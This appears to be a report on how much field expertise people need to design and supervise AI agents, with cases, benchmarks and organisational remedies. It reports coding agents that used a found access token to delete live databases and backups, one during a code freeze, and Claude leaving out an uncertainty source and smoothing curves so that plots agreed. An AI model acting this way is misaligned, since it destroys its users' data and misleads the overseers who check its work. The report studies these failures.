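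The consulting firm Deloitte cited a book that did not exist in a report for the Australian government. The government paid Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars, according to Newsday (2025), to review the system that penalises people on welfare who miss their obligations, and published the report in July 2025. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law, came across the reference, which attributed the book to a colleague at his university. Rudge knew immediately that something was wrong because he had never heard of the book and its title lay outside the colleague's field.

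Rudge's knowledge made him suspicious quickly, but a search of a library catalogue would also have shown that the book didn't exist. A different error would have been harder for an outsider to find. In letters released by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a journalist asked about an article that Deloitte had cited, under the wrong title, to support a point about software design. According to the journalist, the real article is an argument against excessive conditions on welfare. A search would have revealed the wrong title, but someone had to read and understand the article to see that it supported the point poorly.

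According to the letters, Deloitte had used AI to summarise a court case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations, which is probably how the errors got in. As with Topaz, the task looked clerical, but the AI tool could change the content. The department complained about the missing checks and the failure to disclose this use of AI, and asked for the final payment of A$97,587 back. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that its findings were unaffected.

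Other cases also point to a lack of checking more than a lack of expertise. OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) records that only 5 of 45 citations in a report by the accounting firm KPMG were accurate. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-generated text, discovered this without specialist knowledge of the report's subject. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US law firm, certainly knew how to look up a case, but the firm had to apologise to a New York court for incorrect cases in a filing, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*.

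Bove cites legal analyst Damien Charlotin's catalogue of 1,459 legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated material. The total alone doesn't show how many of the filings came from lawyers, or how many filings with invented cases the courts missed.

### Deleted databases

Some agent errors are obvious but happen too fast for a supervisor to prevent. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working in a test environment for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Gizmochina reports that the agent had a problem with its login details, searched the company's files, found an access token and used it to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live customer database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that the same command deleted the backups and that PocketOS's service was down for 30 hours.

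The agent's access explains the deletion better than any gap in its supervisor's knowledge. Even a database specialist watching the screen would have had only nine seconds to understand the command and stop it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blames the companies that supplied the agent and the cloud storage. He has a point, because one command should not be able to destroy both a database and its backups, but he also has an obvious interest in blaming others. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* points out that PocketOS had let the agent work on live systems instead of in a test environment.

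Before the agent started, an experienced database administrator would probably have kept the token out of its reach and stored a backup somewhere else. Those precautions depend on knowledge of computer systems, and knowing the car rental business would not have helped.

A similar incident happened in July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin had evidently understood the danger, since a freeze was in place, but the freeze left the agent able to delete the data.

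### Physicists who supervised AI-written research

The clearest case of expertise exposing errors comes from theoretical physics. In a March 2026 essay for Anthropic, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through all the calculations for a paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026). He gave only written instructions and never edited a file. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron hits its antiparticle. The usual approximations fail at one value of the C-parameter, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there.

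Within three days, Claude had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft. Reading it closely, Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting numbers to make the plots agree. One graph was supposed to show the uncertainty from three sources, but Claude had left one out because it seemed too large, and had then smoothed the curve. Schwartz had asked for a standard procedure and knew what the graph should include. Someone who knew only that it needed a shaded band would have accepted it.

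A more serious mistake was in the formula on which the whole paper depended. Formulas of this kind split a difficult calculation into simpler parts, roughly as follows:

prediction = hard part × jet part × soft part

Claude had carried over a formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula has a hard part that describes the initial high-energy collision, a jet part that describes narrow sprays of particles, and a soft part that describes the low-energy particles around them. The jet part was wrong. Schwartz missed this at first because the formula looked natural, and he then needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Once he told Claude to derive a new jet part, it did so correctly, so repairing the error took far less expertise than finding it.

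Claude also failed to identify which checks to run. When Schwartz named the standard ones, it ran each in about five minutes and found more errors. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught some of Claude's mistakes, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

Schwartz's domain knowledge mattered a great deal here because the models' own checks had missed several of the errors. He had deliberately chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself, which made him an unusually well-prepared supervisor. He estimates that the project took two weeks instead of the three to five months he would have needed alone. The model is now a year old, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes, given how well GPT-6 Astra did on the physics problems Tabarrok describes.

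Another physics paper got past its expert supervisor. In 2025, the physicist Steve Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea came from GPT-5. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that he used one model to propose ideas and another to check them, and warned that even experts can miss an AI model's mistakes.

Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that the rule for how a system changes doesn't depend on the system's state. Hsu's paper proposed a test for whether a nonlinear theory, in which the rule does depend on the state, conflicts with relativity. *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) compared the test's results for different kinds of theory. A theory is local if its rule is built up from separate contributions at each point in space.

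| | Local theory | Nonlocal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear | Passes | Fails |

The two rows are identical, so the test detects whether a theory is local but not whether it is nonlinear. The local nonlinear theory passes, although the physicists Gisin and Polchinski had shown about 35 years earlier that such a theory conflicts with relativity. In such a theory, measuring one of two distant entangled particles, whose states are linked, would instantly change the rule governing the other.

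Hsu acknowledged in his paper that the test was not sufficient by itself. In a comment under Oppenheim's blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Hsu pointed out that the test rules out one recent nonlinear theory and suggested that it might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. Oppenheim's argument is stronger, because that theory is nonlocal and, by his analysis, the test would reject it anyway.

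Hsu is an established physicist, so a lack of training doesn't explain the mistake. The paper mentioned Gisin and Polchinski's work and passed peer review. Its mathematics was correct but addressed a different question from the paper's. Oppenheim reports that when he asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, all three missed the error and recognised it only after explicit prompting. He also missed it at first. In the original version of his blog post, he called the paper unnecessary but gave no reason to think it was wrong. He added the more serious criticism after a closer look.

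## What agent designers need to know about the field

Schwartz caught Claude's errors because he knew the physics and read the draft closely. A designer has to prevent such errors, or make them visible, before anyone uses the agent.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent works out how to do each step, but its designers fixed the steps and their order.

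Designing an agent that prepares treatment requests for insurers requires knowing the right steps. The designers also have to decide whether the agent should submit requests or only draft them, which records it may open, which past requests to test it on, and what makes a request good enough. A request can be complete and well written but give a reason for the treatment that the insurer won't accept. Someone who has never handled such a request might not think to test for unacceptable reasons.

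### From expert systems to language models

In the 1970s and 1980s, designers had to supply all of a field's knowledge themselves. They built expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules taken from specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. According to one rule, a rod-shaped, Gram-negative bacterium that grew without oxygen was probably *Bacteroides*.

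Collecting these rules was slow. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on past cases, and went back to the specialist when the program gave a strange answer. Specialists often struggled to explain how they reached a judgment. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and pioneer of expert systems, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck. The finished programs also had no common sense to use when a case fitted none of their rules.

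A language model learns much of a field's textbook knowledge in training, and a designer can correct the model in plain English. This makes the designer's job smaller but harder to define. The designer has to identify what knowledge the model lacks, or has but doesn't use, rather than write down everything a specialist knows.

### Experiments with skill files

Designers now often put this missing knowledge in a skill file, a written procedure for a kind of task that the agent loads when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 professional tasks, with and without skill files that people had written or selected. A program checked each result. The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

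In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from US river records. Without a skill file, they tried simple cutoffs or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a file that named the US Geological Survey's standard distribution, the Log-Pearson Type III, and explained how to fit it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. The crucial fact was which distribution to use, and a hydrologist could have supplied it in one sentence.

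The gains varied by field:

| Field | Gain in points | Without skill files | With skill files | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
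| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models gain most in fields whose specialised procedures appeared rarely in the models' training data. That would explain why software engineering ranks near the bottom for gains, although some fields have too few tasks for a reliable ranking.

Designers should expect a smaller gain in practice than *SkillsBench* reports. Its reviewers rejected tasks on which the skill files made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain. The files were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for skill files in general. Li and colleagues did not test whether irrelevant text of the same length would have helped, though it seems unlikely that such text would have led to success on the flood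 task.

Short and medium-length files raised success by about 20 points, while the longest raised it by 0.7, although only five tasks had files that long. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports that files helped most when they spelled out a specific workflow, such as a security checklist with the exact commands to run, and less when they described general principles.

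Even good advice can worsen an agent's performance when it doesn't suit the task. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did slightly worse with the files, often because a file prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. *ORAgentBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and routing. Skill files written by experts raised an agent's success rate by about four points on hard tasks but lowered it by about three on easy and medium ones. An expert who writes down the best method therefore also needs to say when a simpler one is enough.

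The agent must also pick the right file. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that success dropped substantially when agents had to decide which files to load, and again when irrelevant files were mixed in with the useful ones. A company that collects hundreds of procedures from its specialists could lose much of their value if its agents choose the wrong files.

### Skill files written by models

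Designers may still need a specialist to write these skill files. Li and colleagues had three agents write files for each task, then gave each agent's files to a fresh session of the same agent. Success fell 8 to 12 points below the rate with no files, whereas files written by people raised it by 18 to 25 points for the same agents.

Badly written procedures may be only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs by two of the agents and found that in ten, the second session never opened the file. In another, writing the file used up the effort that should have gone into the task.

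Some files contained confident mistakes. For a task that involved calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the agent wrote in its file that the coordinates were in millimetres. Following the file in the next session produced a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The file written by a person included a warning against this assumption. But Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre interpretation too, so the agent's reading was evidently defensible.

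Models write much better skill files when they can look things up. In *SkillAlchemy*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the standard skill-writing tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. Compared with having no skill files, agents scored 1.4 points lower with files written without web access and 5.5 points higher with files written with it.

Wang and colleagues then built a more careful system. It first identifies what the task description leaves out. For a guide to planning family trips, for example, it would check whether the advice changes for someone travelling alone. It then searches for sources and accepts a procedure as a general rule only if a source describes it as widely applicable or if sources covering different situations agree on it. Otherwise it keeps the procedure as an example or drops it. The table shows the results for four combinations of model and agent software on the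 *SkillsBench* tasks.

| Source of the skill files | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No files | 35.9% |
| Anthropic's tool, with web access | 40.6% |
| OpenAI's tool, with web access | 42.2% |
| Best earlier automated method | 47.2% |
| People | 54.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' system | 55.8% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be chance, but matching the human files is still impressive. The system took about 23 minutes per task. So for some kinds of work, a designer who doesn't know the field can now get a procedure about as useful as one written by a person.

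The knowledge still came from people, who had published it. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) similarly reports that files a program distilled from material people had made raised average scores from 45.0% to 56.8%. But this works only for knowledge that somebody has written down. The Geological Survey's method is public, but a company's rule about which late payments to flag may exist only in its accountants' heads. Wang and colleagues' files did clearly worse than the human ones in media production, where they tended to describe the overall procedure but omit the exact settings needed at the delicate steps.

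### Rules that agents know but don't follow

An agent may apply a field's checks correctly and then ignore the results. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 tasks based on Six Sigma, a method that factories use to reduce defects. For example, a factory that wants to know whether two machines make parts of different lengths first has to check its measuring gauge. Under the standard used in the paper, the gauge may account for at most 30% of the variation in the study and must distinguish at least five sizes. If the gauge fails, the factory should fix the measurements before it compares the machines.

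The tasks came in versions with the same workflow but different data, so a check passed in one version and failed in another. Thirteen recent models took the right route 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% when a failed check meant they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 of these errors, the agent correctly recorded the failed check and then ran the analysis that the failure ruled out. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.66 out of 1.

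Better instructions helped some models. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that a justified stop would count as finishing the job, Astra's accuracy on failed checks rose from 23% to 79%. But Astra also began to stop when it shouldn't have, and its accuracy on passed checks fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on failed checks.

In a smaller follow-up with two models, Peng and colleagues instead wrote the field's rules into the instructions. A DeepSeek model improved by 25 points on failed checks and did about as well as before on passed ones. Given the same rules, Astra lost 42 points on passed checks, and its gain on failed ones could have been chance. A designer therefore can't assume that a correct instruction will have the intended effect, and needs to test cases where the agent should carry on as well as cases where it should stop.

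Explaining what a rule is for can also matter. In one set of genetics tasks, agents looked for genetic differences between people with and without a disease. If the two groups have entirely separate ancestry, the differences may have nothing to do with the disease, so the comparison should not go ahead. When the instructions gave the numerical limits and explained what a failed check ruled out, three models made the right decision in four of six cases on this ancestry check. With the limits alone, they got none of the six right. Six cases are very few, but the agents evidently needed to be told a consequence that a geneticist would consider too obvious to mention.

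### Setting the standard for a correct result

Peng and colleagues used an automatic scorer that counted any forbidden calculation as an error. They then asked three certified Six Sigma experts to review samples of the agents' work without knowing the scores. Of the 30 decisions in the first sample, the scorer had marked six wrong that at least two of the experts considered acceptable. The researchers revised the scorer as a result. For instance, it now accepts Welch's test, a standard way to compare groups whose measurements vary by different amounts.

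The second sample included 32 decisions that the revised scorer had marked wrong after a failed check. In 15 of them, the experts found that the agent had withheld the invalid result from its report or used an acceptable alternative. They estimated that reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the decisions where a check had failed (95% confidence interval, 31% to 61%). That is still a serious problem, but less extreme than the route scores suggest. A designer who knew only the written rules could easily have built the strict scorer without learning that practitioners would accept some of the work it marked wrong.

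Experts in the same field may also apply different standards. In Peng and colleagues' private collection of reports from real projects, only 16 of the 63 gauge studies applied the rule about distinguishing five sizes. Their benchmark is therefore stricter than common practice, which is defensible but required someone to choose between the two standards.

Peng and colleagues tested whether AI models could replace the experts by giving three models the same 60 reports and questions. Of the reports where a check had failed, the models judged that 72%, 52% and 30% relied on invalid evidence, compared with the experts' 45%. All three models agreed on 34 of the 60 reports, and these unanimous verdicts matched the experts' 88% of the time. An organisation could accept the unanimous verdicts and send the rest to experts, which would roughly halve the experts' reading, but about one in eight of the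 accepted verdicts would be wrong. Peng and colleagues recommend the method only for sorting cases, not for measuring how often agents fail.

### A person and an AI agent build the same verifier

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could design a verifier that looks at screenshots of an agent using websites, for example to buy a product, and decides whether it did what the user wanted. Rosset, who has extensive experience with such agents, spent three weeks and ran 32 experiments to build one. An AI agent spent about a day on the same job, and its verifier reached about 70% of the quality of Rosset's, measured by agreement with human judges beyond chance.

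The AI agent received Rosset's code and design principles, and only had to rewrite about 2,000 lines of instructions for the models inside the verifier. Even so, it made small, cautious edits and missed the large changes that had helped Rosset most. When it started from Rosset's finished version instead, it improved that version further. The scores came from the same 140 recorded runs that guided the changes, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new tasks.

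Roughly half of Rosset's progress came from better criteria for success. Criteria written by a model often included requirements the user had never stated. Rosset and colleagues also had to decide which errors a reasonable user would forgive, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, and which they would not, such as buying a warranty nobody had asked for.

Most people could make these judgments about online shopping. Rosset's expertise was in building verifiers rather than in a trade, so the experiment doesn't establish how well an AI agent would build a verifier for tax returns. It would probably find the criteria harder to get right. But the result with the finished version suggests that it is sensible for an expert to set the main criteria and an AI agent to refine them.

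### Errors in the tests

Designers who use an existing benchmark inherit its errors. WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark for web agents, comes with its own AI judge. An agent running GPT-5 completed 90.6% of the tasks according to that judge, but 71.0% according to Rosset and colleagues' verifier. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because on one set of runs that people had labelled, WebVoyager's judge passed 45% of the failures and the new verifier passed 1%. However, the new verifier also rejected about a third of the successful runs.

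Human labels are not always reliable either. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that experts had labelled as successes for another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, and judged eight to be failures under their own guidelines. Some of those eight labels may be mistakes, but others may reflect a different view of what counts as success.

Even a test written by a specialist needs checking. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), Zhang, Chundur and colleagues used 200 multiple-choice questions that a geochemistry expert had written about PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. They reran every simulation and kept only the 158 questions for which the result matched the official answer and no other option. This check required no further knowledge of geochemistry, yet more than a fifth of the questions failed it, though those 42 were not necessarily wrong.

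The remaining questions were still hard for people. Someone with eight years' experience of PHREEQC answered 60 of a sample of 75 correctly (80%) and declined to answer 13 because their simulation matched none of the options. Without this comparison, a designer might think an agent's score of 80% was poor.

### How companies test agents in use

Published benchmarks rarely fit a company's own work. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 15 used no formal set of test tasks and relied on A/B tests, feedback and monitoring. Of the other five, one built a test set from scratch with answers from experts, and four adapted existing material such as support tickets. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling the data could take months.

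Pan and colleagues also surveyed people who build agents. Of the 31 who answered a question about how they evaluated an agent already in use or on trial, 74% said that people checked its output, 52% used an AI judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method. Every interviewed team with an AI judge combined it with human review. Some sent experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest, which is a good precaution because an AI judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

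The people who check the output may be ordinary users, so these figures don't establish that 74% of agents have expert supervision. The sample is also small and a year old. But the figures are consistent with the interviews, in which teams said they often had no quick way to tell whether an answer was right. A mistake by the insurance agent, for example, may go unnoticed until an insurer delays a patient's approval or somebody loses money.

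When asked why they had built their agents, 80% of the builders mentioned productivity and only 18% mentioned reducing the need for expertise from other disciplines.

### Knowing the field or knowing someone who does

Some people argue that designers must know the field themselves. Outsiders can ask an expert only the questions they think of, and the expert may leave out whatever seems obvious. A geneticist, for example, might not mention ancestry. A designer also makes hundreds of small decisions about wording and tests, too many to discuss with a busy specialist. Rosset could judge each of 32 versions without waiting for anyone. In the fruit-fly laboratory, a designer who didn't know that the method mattered would have had no reason to check more than the final figures.

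The opposing view is that access to experts is enough. Knowledge engineers built useful expert systems without being doctors, and skill files let many agents use one specialist's knowledge. Experts also need help from people who understand agents. In the geochemistry study, three GPT models often did not open the simulator's report when it arrived as a separate file. They answered from a file of their own that gave more decimal places, and often truncated the number instead of rounding it. One reported a pH of 2.75065 as 2.750, when the correct option was 2.751.

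Zhang and colleagues traced this fault by rerunning 11,007 simulations, without a human judge. The expert who wrote the questions had already noticed part of it while reading one model's wrong answers. Telling the models to round correctly didn't help, but when told to answer from the official report, they chose the right option about 99% of the time if they had seen the right value. Knowing which file to trust took some familiarity with PHREEQC, but finding out that the agents weren't reading it took mostly good engineering.

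No experiment has compared agents built by experts in a field with agents built by outsiders who could consult them. The available evidence favours consulting experts, as long as they see what the agent does. Peng and colleagues worked from written standards and reports from real projects, but they didn't learn that their scorer was too strict until experts read the agents' work. An interview at the start of the project would probably not have revealed this. Designers who can't get an expert to read the agent's runs and challenge the tests have much more reason to know the field themselves.

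## How organisations supply the expertise

Organisations rarely have enough experts to assign one to everyone who designs or supervises an agent, so they have to decide where their experts' time is most useful. Some pay specialists to set standards before anyone uses the agent, and others reserve them for reviewing its work. There is more evidence about how much time these arrangements save than about whether they reduce errors.

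### Specialists who write tasks and grade answers

AI companies hire professionals to write test tasks and judge the results, because their own engineers don't know enough about fields such as nursing or tax. For GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their real work. A typical task would take a professional about seven hours. Graders from the same occupation then compared an AI model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which.

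The experts' time makes this expensive. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI laboratories, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. At $85 an hour, a model answer that takes an expert seven hours to write costs about $600, not including the cost of checking it.

OpenAI also built an automatic grader for GDPval. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. A company could therefore use a program for much of this grading without losing much. But if it pays one expert to grade each answer, another expert would quite often disagree with the grade.

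For HealthBench, OpenAI's May 2025 benchmark for health advice, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, such as whether the answer tells someone to seek emergency care. A model checks each answer against the criteria, so OpenAI can score later models without going back to the physicians.

In one test, physicians could improve on answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models but not on those from its April 2025 models. By then, their knowledge was apparently more useful for defining a good answer than for editing one. However, the scores may understate how much their edits helped, because the scoring gave no credit for improvements outside its criteria.

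Specialists at an AI laboratory can improve a model in general, but they have never seen the client's books, so they won't have written a task that covers which late payments the client wants to flag. The client still has to supply that knowledge.

### Engineers who work inside the client's organisation

AI companies also send engineers to work alongside a client's staff for months. The software company Palantir popularised this role under the name "forward-deployed engineer". In February 2026 Marco Argenti, chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, told CNBC that Anthropic engineers had spent six months at the bank, working with its staff to build agents that would account for trades and vet new clients.

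The engineers know how agents fail, and the bank's staff know what a correctly recorded trade looks like. An engineer who sees a colleague reject an agent's draft can immediately ask why. The evidence on agent building favours an arrangement close to this one.

Their time is a large part of the cost and is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on the AI company's invoice. The agents were still in development when Argenti described them, so the example shows how such a project works but not that it prevents errors.

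The engineers also leave eventually. If the accounting rules change a year later and nobody at the bank knows how to test the agent, it may keep applying the old rules.

### Specialists who build agents themselves

Designers can now write an agent's instructions in plain English, so some specialists build their own tools without an engineer. Mark Pike, a lawyer at Anthropic with no coding experience, used Claude to build a tool that checks marketing drafts before they reach the legal team. It flags possible problems by following the lawyers' written guidelines, and the lawyers then review the draft. Anthropic says reviews that used to take two or three days now take 24 hours.

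Anthropic sells the product it was describing, and the figure measures speed rather than how many legal problems got through.

A lawyer who builds a tool can, like Rosset, judge each version without waiting for anyone, but may not know how an agent can fail technically. This lack of technical knowledge matters little if the tool only comments on drafts. If the agent can send emails or delete records, someone who understands computer systems should decide what it can access, as the deleted databases showed.

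### Skill files and their owners

Skill files let many people use one specialist's knowledge. When Anthropic launched its version in October 2025, it quoted a manager at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, who said management accounting work that once took a day now took an hour. This is a customer testimonial in a product announcement, so the controlled tests of skill files are still better evidence.

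Written procedures take work to produce and add to the cost of running an agent. Passi and Singh observed biologists arguing about how much of the scientific method to put in an agent's instructions. Ryo, the lead researcher, found in a small experiment that the agent did "a little worse" with minimal instructions. The fuller version used more tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge. His colleagues also worried that other scientists would not write such detailed instructions, and should not have to. A shared file addresses that worry, because one scientist can write down the method for everyone.

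A mistake in the file can also spread to everyone who relies on it. If a tax rate changes in April and nobody updates the file, every return the agent prepares will contain the same unflagged error. This is the main reason to give each file a named owner who knows the field.

Software teams can already assign owners to files on GitHub, which automatically asks the owner to review any proposed change. This helps prevent bad edits, but a file can still go out of date because a change in a tax rate, for example, doesn't trigger a review. The owner therefore also needs a date for rereading the file and time set aside to do it. The case for assigning owners rests on reasoning like this rather than on a trial.

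### Sign-off by a senior person

A company can also let anyone use an agent but require a senior colleague to approve the result. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that, after several outages, Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. The article cites an internal email obtained by the Financial Times.

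Amazon denies requiring such approval, and says that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI and that none involved code written by AI (Rogelberg, *Proceed with caution*, 2026). Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) also reports that Amazon disputed the new review process. It is therefore safer to treat the rule as a reported plan than as Amazon's practice, and there are no figures on whether it reduced outages.

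The idea is sensible, because someone who has lived through earlier outages is more likely to suspect the next one. But senior engineers have limited time. Suppose one of them approves the work of five juniors, who each submit four changes a day. At 15 minutes per change, that takes five hours a day. If agents double the juniors' output, the same care takes ten hours, so the senior engineer must either delay the juniors' work or cut the time per change to seven and a half minutes. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who found a silent defect spent longer than that, on average, on a single short function.

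Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Rogelberg that tools which produce more code faster can disrupt a company's systems for checking and releasing it.

A second check also adds less if the first one gets worse. If a junior catches 40% of defects and a senior catches 60% of the rest, 24% get through (0.6 × 0.4). If the junior stops checking because the senior will check anyway, 40% get through. Even 24% is optimistic, because the defects the junior misses are probably harder than average for the senior to find.

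An organisation can protect the senior engineer's time by requiring approval only for changes that could do a lot of damage, such as those affecting payments. Most of the juniors' changes would then go ahead without a second reader.

### Sending only some cases to experts

Routing means using a program to decide which cases get an expert's attention. The evidence for it is unusually good in breast screening. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to that procedure or to one in which AI software first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

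| | Two radiologists | AI routing |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The result in the second row, published in January 2026, is the closest to a count of missed errors. That difference could be due to chance, but the results make a large increase in missed cancers unlikely.

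Routing may not explain the whole result. The software also marked suspicious spots on the images, and these marks could account for the extra cancers found at screening. At least one expert still read every mammogram, whereas a company that routes an agent's work usually leaves most of it unread.

That difference matters a lot. In the earlier example, 1,000 tasks contain 40 silent defects, and an expert needs ten minutes per task and catches 60% of the defects they see. Suppose a verifier flags 100 tasks, including 24 of the 40 defective ones.

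| | Expert's time | Defects that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reads everything | 167 hours | 16 |
| Expert reads the flagged tasks | 17 hours | about 26 |
| Same, but the expert catches 90% of the defects they see | 17 hours | about 18 |

Routing saves 90% of the expert's time and lets through about ten more defects. The last row may be realistic, because an expert with few tasks to review and a specific warning about each might well read more carefully. The result then depends mostly on the verifier, which in this example misses 16 defects, so the expert never sees them.

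An organisation can look for defects the verifier missed by giving the expert a random sample of the unflagged tasks, as some of the companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed did. A sample of 90 of the 900 unflagged tasks would contain one or two defects, and the expert would catch about one. This corrects few of the defects, but over several months it shows roughly how many the verifier misses.

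### Training the people who already supervise

Training looks like the cheapest arrangement, since the organisation keeps its existing staff. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, suggests that staff first learn the basics of data and AI, then the technical and legal details of the systems their organisation uses, and finally whatever their own role requires. Several public bodies offer free courses.

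Most of this is knowledge about AI. It should help the accountant remember that an agent may report success too early, but she won't learn from it how another country treats a late payment. The physicians in Pakistan had taken an AI course and still did worse when some of the advice was wrong. Even if the teaching is free, 20 hours for each of 44 physicians comes to 880 hours of working time.

*Looks Fine to Me* makes practice on planted errors, with feedback on the ones missed, look more promising, but this practice also takes expertise. An accounting firm, for example, would need an experienced accountant to invent errors that resemble the agent's real ones, and would have to make sure that no planted error reached a client.

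### Users who take the blame

A company can also assign supervision to someone without supplying any expertise. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams asked to prove they have competent oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

Passi and Singh warn that users in this position may become "moral crumple zones", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A user who formally approves an agent's work can take the blame for a failure that began with the agent's design or the company's deadlines, even if the user had no real way to prevent it. In 2025, OpenAI told users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control", a promise Passi and Singh consider hard to keep.

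Passi and Singh direct their recommendations at the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them, rather than at users. They say builders should make it easy to trace a result back to the steps behind it, for example by letting a user click on a figure to see how the agent got it. Builders should also explain what each setting does and when to use it, and adjust what they show to suit the person and the task. Passi and Singh suggest that an expert doing high-stakes work probably needs detailed records, while a novice may need automatic alerts and a simple summary.

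The last suggestion, simplifying the display for novices, moves the need for domain expertise to the builder, who may not have it either. A summary without the method would have hidden the single-fly error completely, and an alert exists only if the builder expected the problem.

For deployers, Passi and Singh recommend three changes:

- Before adopting an agent, secure the right to see its records and to commission an independent review after a failure. Decide in advance what counts as an incident, and include the use of a wrong method as well as security breaches.
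- Name the people who can stop an agent, withdraw its access, order a rerun or challenge a result. Give them time and training for this as a recognised part of their job, and work out what domain expertise they need.
- Add review by teams and by the organisation as a whole, so that supervision doesn't end with whoever happens to be at the keyboard.

This advice follows from what Passi and Singh saw in the fly laboratory and from earlier research on automation, but they did not test it. The second item is the most convincing, because it addresses problems found throughout the experiments and interviews, such as reviewers who see an error but leave it in and developers who approve code because they have no time to understand it. It also takes the most time from other work, since people produce nothing else while they review.

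### Where future reviewers will come from

All these arrangements rely on experienced people, most of whom learned their field by doing junior work. If agents do that work instead, an organisation may train fewer of the people it will later need. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that human control over AI may be eroding the competence it depends on.

If a firm hires fewer juniors, the resulting shortage of reviewers could stay hidden for years. A firm with 50 reviewers might lose five a year and replace them by hiring ten juniors a year, half of whom become reviewers after five years. If it cuts hiring to four juniors a year, it still has 50 reviewers five years later, because the juniors it had already hired replace those who leave. After that it gains two reviewers a year and loses five, so ten years after the cut it has 35. If managers only then hire more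 juniors, the first of them will take another five years to become reviewers.

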